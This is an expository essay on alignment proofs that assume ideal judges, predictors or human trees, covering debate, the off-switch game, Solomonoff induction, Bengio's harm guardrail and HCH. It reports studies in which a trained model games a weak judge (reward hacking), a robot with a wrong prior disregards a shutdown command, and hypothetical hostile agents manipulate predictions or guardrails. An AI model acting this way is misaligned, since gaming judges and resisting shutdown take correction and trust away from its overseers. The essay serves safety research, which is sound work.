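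Only completeness, the guarantee that an honest prover can win, depends on stability. Without stability, the protocol may reject a correct argument, but an honest estimator can still prevent a dishonest prover from profiting on average. The paper describes stability as a requirement for usefulness, not safety. This requirement excludes many mathematical proofs, in which one wrong step ruins the result, and the paper suggests having a computer check those instead. The earlier preprint defined stability using conditional probabilities, which made its main theorem wrong. The July 2026 version uses the separate probability of each subclaim and corrects the proof.

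Completeness also requires the honest prover to know the answer to every subclaim that comes up. If it does, and a stable argument exists, the prover answers almost all questions correctly at a suitable equilibrium of the training game. The reward for honesty is small, about 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ for an argument with d levels. With ρ = 4 and five levels, developers would need on the order of 1,000 debates to get a useful training signal. Picking one of ten subclaims at random at each level would instead require about 100,000 debates.

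The estimator has to be larger than the prover by a factor that includes 2^(3q), which is about a billion for ten subclaims. The proof constructs the estimator by repeatedly comparing its probabilities with the truth, which according to the paper cannot actually be done. So the theorem proves that a good estimator exists, but developers have to hope that training finds one.

### Judges who make systematic errors

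Both theorems assume that the final human answers are right. In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues raised the open question of whether debate could still work if the oracle gave wrong answers to some subset of questions. Random disagreement is easier to handle because repeated questions average it out. If most raters make the same mistake, asking even 20 million of them will not correct it.

Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, suggested a partial remedy. Suppose people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, but nobody knows which ones. The protocol lets the debater attacking a claim overwrite the human answers to any set of questions up to that fraction. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, the defender can win only with an argument that holds under every such set of errors.

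It is unclear which set of questions ε should be measured over. People might be wrong on 1 per cent of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters choose the questions, and they may steer the debate so that nearly all the questions come from that 1 per cent. Irving points out that developers can observe which questions the debaters ask, but they still have to assume that people are right about most of those. A commenter asked how to measure ε when many of the questions have no known answer. One reply suggested comparing the human raters with larger teams of experts who take more time.

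Irving has also argued that this problem is separate from training. Even if people evaluated every branch of an argument, without using debate to save time, systematic bias could make the result unsafe. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* raises the related doubt that debate has no good way to combine correlated evidence. Several subclaims may look well supported because they rest on the same error.

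### Experiments with real judges

Recent experiments replace the oracle with people or weaker AI models. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) report the largest gain for human judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They recruited 507 people for five experiments on little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. Each person chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite sides, and chose again. About half started with a mistaken belief about the general topic.

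Debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. In the comparison condition, consultancy, a single AI argued for one answer, and accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, a change that could be due to chance. A weighted combination of several judges' votes reached 65.3 per cent. Guessing would score 50 per cent, so even with these improvements the judges are far from the oracle in the theorems. Among AI judges, accuracy rose from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent for GPT-5.2 but fell from 85.3 to 79.0 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance.

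An earlier experiment, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), tested human judges on factual claims about COVID-19. Debate improved their accuracy by 6.9 per cent overall, to 70.1 per cent, while consultancy lowered it by 1.3 per cent. But in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found that manipulative styles of argument moved the verdicts of 369 human judges by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed earlier work on simple oversight methods and concluded that human evaluators probably did well partly because they knew things the AI models did not. That advantage will shrink as models improve.

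With AI judges, researchers can check thousands of verdicts against known answers. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) paired stronger debaters with weaker judges on programming and logic problems. One model proposed a solution, and a critic agreed or disagreed with it. Debate improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points over consultancy in three of five pairings and had no clear effect in the other two. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference.

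None of the debaters in these experiments had been trained to beat their judge. Training against the judge is the harder test, because it rewards a model for finding the judge's mistakes. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics problems, with the weaker Flash Lite as a fixed judge. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell.

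With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 without debate and 77.3 when an answer key set the reward. The main benefit was that accuracy stayed near its peak, since a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training. But this worked only when each critique was limited to 150 words or fewer. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

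The judge in this experiment was a fixed program that answered whatever the protocol asked, much like the oracle in the theorems. It failed because some of its answers were wrong and training rewarded the critic for eliciting them. I find this failure more informative about the theorems than the gains in accuracy, because it tests their most important assumption under the pressure a real system would apply.

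### The off-switch game

Another group of proofs idealizes the human as someone who always makes the right choice. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues asked when a robot would let a person turn it off. The robot is considering an action whose value to the person is u. The person knows u, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, which has a value of zero, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off.

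A rational person allows the action exactly when u is positive. Waiting is then worth the average of u with negative values counted as zero, which is never less than the value of acting or switching off. Suppose the robot thinks u is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting is worth 2 on average, switching off is worth 0, and waiting is worth 6. The robot's uncertainty about u therefore gives it a reason to leave the switch alone.

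The result still holds if the person sometimes makes mistakes. If they make the wrong choice with probability p, waiting is worth 6 − 10p and is still the best option as long as p is below 0.4. This threshold is lower for a robot that is more confident in the action.

Ryan Carey showed in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) that a robot can lose its incentive to obey a shutdown command if programmers make a mistake in describing the possible rewards. Suppose a programming error makes the robot certain that u, the value of its action, is +10 when it is really −10. The robot then values acting now at 10 and waiting at 10 − 10p, where p is the chance of human error. If p is even slightly above zero, the robot will act without waiting. If the person tries to press the switch, the robot can interpret this only as human error.

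The person in this example may be perfectly rational, but the proof also requires the robot's model to include the truth. It gives no protection when the model is wrong, which is when people most need the switch. Carey argued for designs that obey shutdown commands under weaker assumptions, such as that one small, verified module works correctly, rather than that everything the robot believes about human values is correct.

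## Ideal predictors: guarantees that assume perfect Bayesian inference

The robot in Carey's example goes wrong because its model of the world leaves out the truth. An obvious remedy is a predictor that leaves out as little as possible. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff described one that considers every hypothesis a computer could run, and some safety proposals assume a predictor much like it.

### Solomonoff induction

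Suppose we have seen the bits 0101 and want to predict the next one. Solomonoff induction uses every program that, when run on a fixed universal computer, prints output starting with 0101. It gives a program of n bits the weight 2⁻ⁿ, so a 20-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as a 30-bit one. The probability that the next bit is 0 is the total weight of the programs that print 0 next, divided by the total weight of those that print either 0 or 1 next. Once we see the actual bit, we discard the programs that printed the other one. This is Bayesian inference with a prior that favours simple hypotheses.

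Suppose a program of K bits generates the sequence. That program is never ruled out, so the total weight of the surviving programs never falls below 2⁻ᴷ. The total starts at 1 or less, and it at least halves each time the predictor makes an error, meaning that it gave the correct bit a probability of one half or less. The predictor therefore makes at most K errors, however long the sequence is.

For random sequences, *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives an error bound that holds whenever some program can compute the true probabilities. *Ultimate Intelligence Part I* (2015) bounds the total expected squared error at roughly 0.7·K, where K here is the length of that program. K depends on the choice of universal computer, and *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) notes that a poor choice can make the bound arbitrarily large.

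No computer can carry out this procedure exactly. Finding the weights requires determining which programs will eventually print the observed bits, and no algorithm can do this for every program. Running more programs for longer gives better approximations, but nobody can tell how far off they are.

Marcus Hutter's AIXI, which dates from 2000, turns the predictor into an agent. Its programs take the agent's actions as input and print observations and rewards. At each step, AIXI averages the future reward of every plan over all the programs that fit its history, then takes the first action of the best plan. A bad choice of universal computer, which determines the prior, does more damage to an agent than to a predictor. A predictor recovers from a bad prior because it sees the next bit whatever it predicted. But if an agent's prior implies that any unfamiliar action leads to zero reward forever,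 the agent may never try one and so never learn otherwise.

### A bound on the probability of harm

A Bayesian predictor could also serve as a guardrail that blocks an agent's actions when they are too likely to cause harm. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, looked for conditions under which such a check comes with a guarantee. Several theories may fit the data but disagree about the danger, and averaging their estimates can understate it if the true theory is in the minority. Their guardrail therefore relies on the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible.

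In the simplest case the observations are independent. For a proposed action, the guardrail picks the theory with the largest product p·h, where p is the theory's posterior probability and h is the probability of harm under it. Let p\* and h\* be the same quantities for the true theory. Then p·h ≥ p\*·h\*, because the guardrail picked the largest product. With enough data the true theory becomes the most probable one, so p\* ≥ p. Therefore h ≥ h\*, which means the guardrail's estimate of the probability of harm is at least as high as the true one. The theorem gives no bound on how much data is enough.

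An agent's observations usually depend on its earlier actions, so they are not independent, and the true theory may never become the most probable. But with probability at least 1 − δ, its posterior never falls below δ times its prior. The guardrail can therefore keep every theory whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of itself and all more probable theories. If α is smaller than δ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the highest harm estimate among the kept theories is an upper bound on the true risk, for every action and at every time.

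This guarantee can make the guardrail overly cautious. If the true theory has a prior of one in a thousand and we want 99 per cent confidence, α must be below one in 100,000, and any theory with that much support can block an action. With Solomonoff's weights, a true theory of 1,000 bits could have a prior near 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. The guardrail would then have to take into account theories so improbable that it might block almost every action.

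Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on an agent that chose among ten slot-machine arms. A payout above a certain level made the machine explode and ended the episode. The agent started with 1,024 equally likely theories about the payouts, so 95 per cent confidence would require α to be below about 0.00005. With α close to zero, the guardrail rejected nearly all actions, so explosions were rare but the agent earned little. With α close to one, it rarely intervened and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it did about as well as a guardrail that averaged over the theories.

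Exact inference doesn't settle what counts as harm either. One theory may predict actual harm and another recorded harm, and no evidence can distinguish them while the recording works. If the recording fails, the data favour the theory that predicts recorded harm, which is the wrong one. A small enough α keeps both theories in the set until the first failure. If tampering with the record is harmful under the right theory, the guardrail may be able to block the first attempt to tamper.

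### When the true theory is missing

The guarantee requires the true theory to have a positive prior. Suppose an action causes harm 10 per cent of the time, but the predictor considers only two theories, which have equal priors and put the rate at 1 per cent and 40 per cent. The guardrail blocks any action with an estimated risk above 5 per cent, and α is 0.001. If either theory were true, the bound would hold with more than 99 per cent probability.

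In 100 supervised trials, 10 cause harm. The odds in favour of the 1 per cent theory are then

(0.01/0.40)¹⁰ × (0.99/0.60)⁹⁰ ≈ 3,600 to 1.

Each harmful trial favours the 40 per cent theory, but the 90 harmless ones outweigh them. The theory's posterior falls to about 0.0003, which is below α, so the guardrail drops it. The guardrail then puts the risk at 1 per cent and approves an action that causes harm one time in ten. More data of the same kind makes this worse. After 200 trials, the odds are about 13 million to 1 against the 40 per cent theory. If the predictor had also included a 10 per cent theory with a prior of only one in a thousand, that theory would have been favoured over the 1 per cent theory by nearly 3,800 to 1 after the first 100 trials.

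The predictor in this example eventually settles on one theory, but Bengio and colleagues give another example in which it never does. Suppose a coin is fair, but the predictor considers only two theories, that it lands heads 90 per cent of the time or that it lands tails 90 per cent of the time. A surplus of five heads gives odds of 9⁵, or 59,049, to 1 for the first theory. Over endless tosses the surplus swings arbitrarily far in both directions, so the predictor becomes almost certain of each false theory infinitely often.

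Solomonoff induction avoids both failures if some program can compute the true probabilities, but a predictor that runs on a real computer has to leave out some hypotheses.

### What to ask a perfect predictor

Even a predictor that makes no mistakes can give dangerous answers. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger et al., 2023) examines how people might safely use an accurate predictor. For example, they could ask it to predict the text of an excellent future paper on AI safety. But the predictor has to consider who might have written such a paper, and one possible author is a hostile superintelligence.

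Suppose the predictor gives a one in a thousand chance that a hostile AI already exists, and that this AI would produce the requested text half the time. If people would produce a text that good one time in ten, the hostile AI accounts for about 0.5 per cent of the predicted texts. If people would do so only one time in 10,000, it accounts for 83 per cent. *Conditioning Predictive Models* describes the general problem that getting more from the predictor requires conditioning on something less likely, which adds to this "simulation risk". Conditioning on a good outcome can still do substantially better than just hoping for one if the predictor thinks it much less than 50 per cent likely that a hostile superintelligence already exists.

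### Agents inside the prior

In 2016 Paul Christiano argued that Solomonoff's prior could itself mislead people who used it for important decisions. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, a 2020 restatement by Mark Xu, develops the argument roughly as follows:

1. Some very short programs simulate whole universes. Xu estimates that 10 to 1,000 bytes are enough for one in which intelligent beings evolve.
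2. These beings may work out that people in other universes make decisions using Solomonoff's prior.
3. To influence those decisions, they can take control of whatever part of their universe the program prints out, and make it match what the people observe.
4. The program then predicts well and keeps its weight. When an important decision comes, the beings print whichever prediction serves their own aims.

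The honest program has to specify our physics and also which camera or keyboard the data comes from, which may take many bits. The beings may need fewer bits to specify the camera or keyboard, because they care only about places where someone is making an important decision. If their program is ten bits shorter than the honest one, it has 1,024 times the weight. Solomonoff's error bound doesn't help, because it limits how many errors the predictor makes but not when it makes them.

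One objection is that a program that predicts correctly and later cheats must be longer than one that never cheats. Xu answers that the program contains only the simulated physics, and the beings themselves come up with the plan to cheat. Another objection is that beings with different aims would cancel each other out. Xu thinks that a single simple universe might dominate, or that each civilization might act only occasionally, at random. The blogger nostalgebraist remains unpersuaded in *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument*. A third objection is that beings in a computable universe can't compute Solomonoff's prior, so they can only approximate what its users will conclude.

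Cole Wyeth came to take the argument more seriously in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025). Solomonoff induction doesn't account for running on a computer inside the world it predicts. It may therefore assign low probability to its data coming from a robot's sensor, and give too much weight to a universe whose inhabitants would single out that sensor. But Wyeth also lists demanding requirements: the other universe must be simple, evolve intelligent life fairly early and have vast computing power, and its inhabitants must care a great deal about influencing other universes. The hypothesis that they will interfere also loses weight the longer they don't. Wyeth guesses that the prior probably isn't malign "in practice".

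A commenter on Wyeth's post suggested considering only programs below a set length and running time, which makes the predictor computable and preserves a similar error bound. Others replied that a program could still err only at the moments that matter, and that the time limit would usually exclude our universe as a hypothesis. The restriction may therefore remove the true theory, as in the example with the 10 per cent risk.

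The disagreement is hard to settle because it depends on the relative lengths of programs that nobody can write down, and each bit of difference in length changes the odds by a factor of two. This problem affects the 2024 harm bound less than it affects a weighted average. As long as the true theory stays in the candidate set, a hostile theory that predicts a harmful action will be safe can't lower the guardrail's estimate. Hostile theories can only cause false alarms, though their authors might benefit from those too.

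### A trained network in place of the posterior

Christiano's argument applies even if inference is exact. A separate objection is that developers would have to use a trained neural network, which may match the ideal predictor on the training data but differ elsewhere. Bengio and colleagues listed this among their open problems in 2024, and asked how to ensure that the agent hasn't learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator. If the estimator wrongly passes one harmful action in a million, an agent that proposes harmful actions at random needs about a million attempts to get one through, while an agent that has learned where the estimator fails needs far fewer.

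*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that any algorithm that labels every agent safe or unsafe is always wrong about some agent. That agent runs the algorithm on its own code and then does the opposite of what the label predicts. It couldn't do this to Solomonoff induction, which no program can compute. The weakness therefore comes from replacing the ideal predictor with a real one, as it does when a hash function replaces a random oracle. This argument doesn't apply to a guardrail that checks each action, because the guardrail judges the action after the agent has chosen it.

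The Scientist AI programme, which began in 2025, tries to deal with approximation directly. It aims to build a predictor that has no goals of its own and could check the actions of other systems. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson et al., 2026) describes two main safeguards. The training data presents most text as evidence that someone made a claim, and states only direct measurements, proofs and program outputs as facts. Training also never rewards the predictor for what happens after people use its answers, which removes any direct incentive to make manipulative predictions.

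If training converges to the exact posterior, and a guardrail based on that posterior is adequate, the system is safe in the limit. The main theorem covers every earlier stage of training as well. It calls a predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the odds of a specified harm by more than a set amount, and it groups predictors into bands with similar training loss. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and let C be the largest factor by which training multiplies that share within a band. Then

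probability that training has produced a dangerous predictor ≤ C·R.

If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the bound is one in a million. The proof takes only a few lines once we assume a limit on C. Neither number can be computed directly in practice, and tests can show that R is large but can't certify that it is small.

The argument for a small R is that serious harm requires many coordinated mistakes. Bengio and colleagues imagine a mental-health chatbot whose guardrail would have to miss the danger 100 times with each of 100 users for such harm to occur. If each miss had an independent probability of 1 per cent, the probability of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They present this only as an illustration, since the theorem doesn't assume independence. Independence seems unlikely for a neural network, because a network that fails to recognize one kind of manipulation will probably miss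 it in every conversation, so all 10,000 mistakes could have a single cause. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge in the appendix that R may not be small if harmful errors lie in directions that barely affect the training loss.

The theorem also does not establish whether the exact posterior reflects the relevant dangers. The framework requires at least one hypothesis to be a correct causal model. Bengio and colleagues justify this requirement by noting that natural language, mathematics and code can express every known scientific theory. The theorem does not cover misuse, honest mistakes from too little data or computing power, or the safety of agents built on the predictor. *AI Safety* (2026) therefore treats Scientist AI as one part of a larger system with independent verification and operational controls.

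Bengio and colleagues respond to the concern about malicious agents inside the hypotheses by arguing that a posterior can describe such an agent without being one. If the evidence supported the agent's existence, the posterior would predict the harm it causes and the guardrail would become stricter. This works for a hypothesis that predicts the harm openly, but in Christiano's scenario the simulated beings control the prediction and can make a harmful action appear safe. If their hypothesis dominated the posterior, a harmful predictor could count as safe under the theorem, because the theorem measures danger with that same posterior.

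## Unbounded amplification: proofs that assume unlimited copies of a careful human

An AI system could predict what one careful person would say instead of predicting the whole world. That sounds safer, but some questions are too hard for a person to answer. Paul Christiano proposed giving the person help from an unlimited number of copies of themselves.

### HCH

*Humans Consulting HCH* (paulfchristiano, 2018), a post first published in 2016, describes a person called Hugh who has a machine that answers each question exactly as Hugh would if he could also use the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult further copies, and so on without limit. Christiano called this process HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". It was the best way he knew to specify a person's "enlightened judgment" precisely, though he thought it had plenty of problems.

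Suppose Hugh has to prove a theorem and sees that three lemmas would be enough. He asks the machine to prove each one. A copy that receives a lemma either proves it or asks for proofs of smaller lemmas, and each proof goes back to whoever asked for it.

The definition doesn't always determine an answer. If Hugh passes every question on unchanged and repeats the reply, any answer fits the definition. A commenter suggested a worse case, an answer that brainwashes whoever reads it into giving the same answer. Christiano agreed that HCH has several solutions unless the chain of questions must end, and said someone would have to rule out the bad ones.

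The commenter also asked what a finite tree could do if it had ten levels and each copy could make ten queries and think for one day. Such a tree contains about 1.1 billion copies, who together work for three million years. Christiano guessed that it could get roughly from no knowledge of calculus to general relativity, but said most people were less optimistic. The commenter replied that one day isn't even enough to become fluent in calculus. No copy has longer than a day, so the tree would have to get to general relativity without any copy who is fluent in calculus.

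### Iterated amplification

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed a way to approximate such a tree by training a model. They called it iterated amplification:

1. A person receives a question and breaks it into subquestions.
2. Copies of the current model answer the subquestions.
3. The person combines their answers into an answer to the original question.
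4. The developers train the model to give that answer directly, then repeat the process with the improved model.

At first the model answers at random, so it can learn only from questions the person can answer alone. Once it can answer those, it helps the person with slightly harder ones. If every round worked perfectly, ten rounds would produce a model that answers like a ten-level tree, although the developers never run more than one level at a time.

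To compare two designs for a transit system, for example, the person might ask about costs, usefulness and risks, then weigh the answers. No outside measure determines which design is better, so the model has to learn the person's values from how they combine the answers.

The ideal version of this scheme assumes an unlimited tree, a person who responds safely to every question, and a model that imitates the result without error. Any one of these assumptions can fail while the others hold. More computing power allows a larger tree but doesn't protect the person from misleading questions. Even if nothing could mislead the person, the model might still learn to imitate the result badly.

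*Humans Consulting HCH* also defines versions of HCH that people could build. For a real prediction algorithm P, HCHᴾ is P's prediction of what a person would say after consulting HCHᴾ. Christiano did not know whether HCHᴾ would be as capable as P, or whether it would still reflect the person's judgement. He hoped for both only if the person was "suitably prudent and wise".

### What an unlimited tree can compute

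In 2020 the researcher Evan Hubinger classified alignment proposals by the problems they could solve, extending the earlier PSPACE analysis of debate. He replaced the human with a polynomial-time algorithm that can query the model, and he assumed that the model has unlimited computing power and that its training succeeded perfectly. A proposal "accesses" a complexity class if, for every problem in the class, the human has a strategy that makes any such model answer correctly.

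Simply imitating the human gives P, the class of problems a computer can solve in polynomial time. Hubinger showed that amplification reaches at least PSPACE, and his follow-up post, *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, improved this to EXP, the problems solvable in exponential time. The proof uses a Turing machine, a model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape and moves at most one cell per step. To find the machine's state and current symbol at step i, the human asks for the state and symbol at step i − 1 and for the symbols in the two neighbouring cells, then applies one rule. The copies answer these questions the same way, back to step 0, where the answer is known. The questions stay short even when the computation is very long, because a step number near 2¹⁰⁰⁰ has only about 300 digits.

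Each copy's work is easy, but the number of copies at least doubles with every step of the computation. A 300-step computation would need more than 10⁹⁰ copies, while one person with pencil and paper could finish it in an afternoon. The theorem leaves out this growth because it assumes a model that already gives the tree's answers. If the copies can also pass one another pointers to texts of any length, the scheme can solve any problem that an algorithm can decide.

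One reader took the assumption of a polynomial-time human literally. Another objected that nobody can multiply a trillion numbers, although that takes only polynomial time, while people can solve small cases of problems thought to lie outside P. Complexity classes describe how work grows with the size of the input, whereas a person has fixed limits. On this view, the proofs are analogies for how a scheme could outperform a human. Hubinger replied that the proofs needed the assumptions, and that the results could reasonably be read as something like analogies for each proposal's theoretical power.

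The reader who took the assumption at face value also objected that nobody can build the perfectly trained model if no physical machine can solve problems outside P. Safety arguments about that model would then not cover the models people actually train. Hubinger mostly agreed, but didn't think this was necessarily bad news for the proposals. He took it to mean researchers needed guarantees for imperfect models too.

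The literal premise is false, so the theorem can't certify a real system. But it does show that a tree of people limited to short questions and answers can, in principle, solve problems that no one person could. The theorem also assumes that every answer is right, and a large tree is very sensitive to errors.

### How errors grow, and when voting helps

Suppose an answer depends on 10,000 sub-answers, all of which must be right, and each is wrong with an independent probability of 0.1 per cent. The chance that none is wrong is

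0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.000045,

or about 0.005 per cent. For a 90 per cent chance of success, the error rate would have to be about one in 95,000.

If the errors are independent, majority voting removes most of them with only a few copies per subquestion. When three copies answer each yes-or-no subquestion, the majority is wrong only if at least two copies are. The error rate falls from 0.1 per cent to about 0.0003 per cent, and the chance that all 10,000 answers are right rises to 97 per cent, or 99.99 per cent with five copies.

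Now suppose that one question in 1,000 misleads every copy in the same way. Each copy still has an error rate of 0.1 per cent, but the votes always agree, so the chance of success stays at 0.005 per cent however many copies vote. Even if only one error in a hundred is shared, voting can't raise the chance of success above about 90 per cent. The copies in HCH are identical, which makes shared errors especially likely.

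### Reliability and security amplification

Christiano treated the two kinds of error as separate problems. Another of his posts, *Universality and security amplification*, starts from copies that are "corrigible", meaning they cooperate honestly and help people notice and correct mistakes. Reliability amplification takes copies that occasionally fail by chance and tries to combine them into a group that fails less often.

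Ordinary voting isn't enough for this, because a question like "What should we do next?" may have many good answers. If there are 99 good answers and one bad one, and copies pick at random because they can't recognize one another's good answers, the group picks the bad one 1 per cent of the time. Christiano therefore suggested that three copies discuss the question, each propose an action, and then vote for every proposal they approve of. This requires the copies to be about equally capable, since a much cleverer malicious copy could get the others to approve a harmful proposal.

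The starting error rate also matters. Suppose each answer needs ten correct sub-answers, and a vote then decides among three independent attempts. If 0.1 per cent of sub-answers are wrong, about 1 per cent of attempts will be wrong, and the vote reduces that to 0.03 per cent, so reliability improves with each level up the tree. If 1 per cent of sub-answers are wrong, 9.6 per cent of attempts will be wrong, and the vote reduces that only to 2.6 per cent, so reliability gets worse with each level.

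Security amplification deals with inputs that consistently make a person fail, which Christiano calls attacks. If a clever argument could persuade him to sabotage the group, it would also persuade ten copies of him. He proposes breaking each query into pieces too simple to contain an attack, so that no copy sees the whole argument.

To make "simple" precise, he imagines a process that generates random queries and defines a query's complexity as −log µ, where µ is the probability that the process produces it. Half the time, the process first generates another query, then picks a subquery that arises in answering it. A subquery that could have come from many different queries is therefore more probable, and so simpler, than any one of them. If each query has 16 subqueries, a subquery has to leave out about five bits of information about the original query to be simpler than it.

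The scheme works only if the pieces become simple enough that no attack exists at their level of complexity. Christiano estimated that ten people could write about two million test queries a year, and that deliberately looking for attacks would make the search 10 to 1,000 times as effective. He felt fairly safe assuming that 10⁸ random queries contain no attack on a careful overseer, but not 10³⁰. These numbers correspond to about 27 and 100 bits of complexity, and he did not know where between them attacks would begin.

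Breaking up every query also makes the system less capable. If no translator may see a whole French sentence, the translation gets worse, and after enough rounds the system may only be able to recommend a dictionary. Christiano hoped that a large enough group of such limited overseers could still learn to use outside expertise. He also warned that safe individuals don't guarantee a safe group. One copy might harmlessly describe what a user wants, and another might work out which behaviour best satisfies that description. Together they would build an optimizer that may not accept correction, although neither intended to.

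### Experiments on decomposition

Christiano and colleagues tested iterated amplification on five artificial tasks. In one, the model received a rule for shuffling up to 64 items and had to find where an item ends up after as many as 63 shuffles. Amplification splits a question about 2k shuffles into two questions about k shuffles, with the second starting where the first ends. The model learned all five tasks almost as quickly as one trained on correct answers, but it needed 6,000 to 24,000 examples of how to split a question, while the other model needed tens of millions of correct answers.

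Accuracy fell slightly with each level of decomposition, because each answer depended on several answers from the level below. A hand-written algorithm replaced the human, so the experiments couldn't show whether people can decompose real problems. The research organization Ought studied that question in its factored-cognition trials, where people worked on small parts of a problem without seeing the whole.

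Language models can now choose their own decompositions. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) let a model write code to examine a long prompt and call itself on pieces of it. The method handled prompts more than ten times as long as the model's normal limit. With GPT-5 on four kinds of long-text task, its median improvement was 26 per cent over a method that summarizes earlier text and 13 per cent over the coding agent Claude Code.

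In *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, Yang, Srebro and Li (2026) proved that every computable problem has a recursive decomposition in which each subtask needs exponentially less text in view than ordinary step-by-step reasoning. They also trained models to solve logic puzzles and search Go positions recursively, which improved accuracy on long problems in both tasks. Like Hubinger's proof, the theorem shows that a suitable decomposition exists, but not how often a trained model will make mistakes in carrying it out.

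*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest test of error growth. Its system, MAKER, solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. For each move, the small model gpt-4.1-mini received the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new position. MAKER kept sampling answers until one had three more votes than any other.

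If the right answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong one, it gets k votes ahead first with probability

1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

At an error rate of one in 1,000, a run without voting would almost certainly fail. Requiring a lead of two votes gives about a 35 per cent chance of a perfect run, and requiring a lead of three gives 99.9 per cent. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer task needs few extra votes per step.

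These figures assume independent errors. When Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on 10,000 random steps, no step went wrong both times. In the full run, however, if overlong and badly formatted answers are counted as errors, the first two votes were both wrong on many more steps than the one or two expected from independent errors. MAKER discarded such answers, which removed some of the shared errors, but one step still needed 18 rounds of voting.

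*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) compares MAKER's structure to an error-correcting code. The paper's mathematical model covers agents that sometimes fail to answer, but not debaters, whose messages can be "confidently wrong".

MAKER's success is therefore limited evidence for HCH. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy, every step had one correct answer, and nobody was trying to mislead the model. They report promising early results with models that choose their own decomposition, but only for multiplying large numbers. Voting also requires the right answer to be more likely than any wrong one. If the model is right 40 per cent of the time on a step and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer, requiring a three-vote lead lowers the chance of a correct answer to 23 per cent.

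## How far the cryptographic precedent carries over to alignment

Proofs about ideal judges, ideal predictors and unlimited trees of humans have the same form as a random oracle proof, but they may fail in different places, and the repairs used in cryptography may not work for them. The few direct comparisons of the two fields are mostly between security proofs in general and safety proofs in general.

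### Published comparisons

*Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness*, published in 2013 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI alignment, gives three reasons why the term "provable security" misleads people. First, a security proof assumes that some problem is hard. Second, its formal requirements may leave out something an attacker can do. Michael Rabin proved in 1979 that his encryption scheme was as hard to break as factoring, but Ron Rivest soon pointed out that an attacker could break it much more easily by tricking the user into decrypting a chosen ciphertext. Third, the proof may be wrong. Boldyreva and colleagues published a signature scheme in 2007 with an undetected error in its four-page proof, and other researchers broke the scheme two years later.

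MIRI expected the gap in the requirements to be worse for AI, because defining a "friendly" AI involves a lot of philosophy. It still recommended proofs as more precise than any other method. The post also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's point that a formal proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as one of ten, since the steps are not independent sources of failure. A tree of human answers lacks this advantage, because any answer can be wrong. None of MIRI's three reasons concerns ideal components, so the failures of the random oracle model are a fourth reason.

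Scott Aaronson raises a different difficulty in *Theory and AI Alignment*, the text of a talk from October 2025. Theorems like IP = PSPACE apply only once someone has put the statement to be verified into mathematical form. Nobody has done so for "this AI will be nice and will do what I want", and Aaronson suggested that this might be 90 per cent of the problem. The debate theorems partly avoid the difficulty by letting human answers define what is correct, but someone still has to write the instructions that determine which questions people answer. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), which replaces the two debaters with a single prover, has the same requirement. It leaves for future work the case where the verifier doesn't even have a description of the computation, as when people train an AI system to do something they can't do themselves.

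A commenter asked Paul Christiano why cryptography hadn't made him much more pessimistic about alignment, as it had the commenter. One argument for pessimism is that cryptographers needed decades to define "secure" precisely, and that alignment concepts are harder to define and experiments harder to run. Christiano replied that theorists can usually describe the attacks that a practical system's proof doesn't cover, and that such attacks succeed mainly because people don't give security enough priority. He wrote that he might become more pessimistic if he went through concrete cases of analyses that were wrong in subtle and surprising ways. He also doubted the analogy, because alignment seemed to him more about not creating an adversary in the first place.

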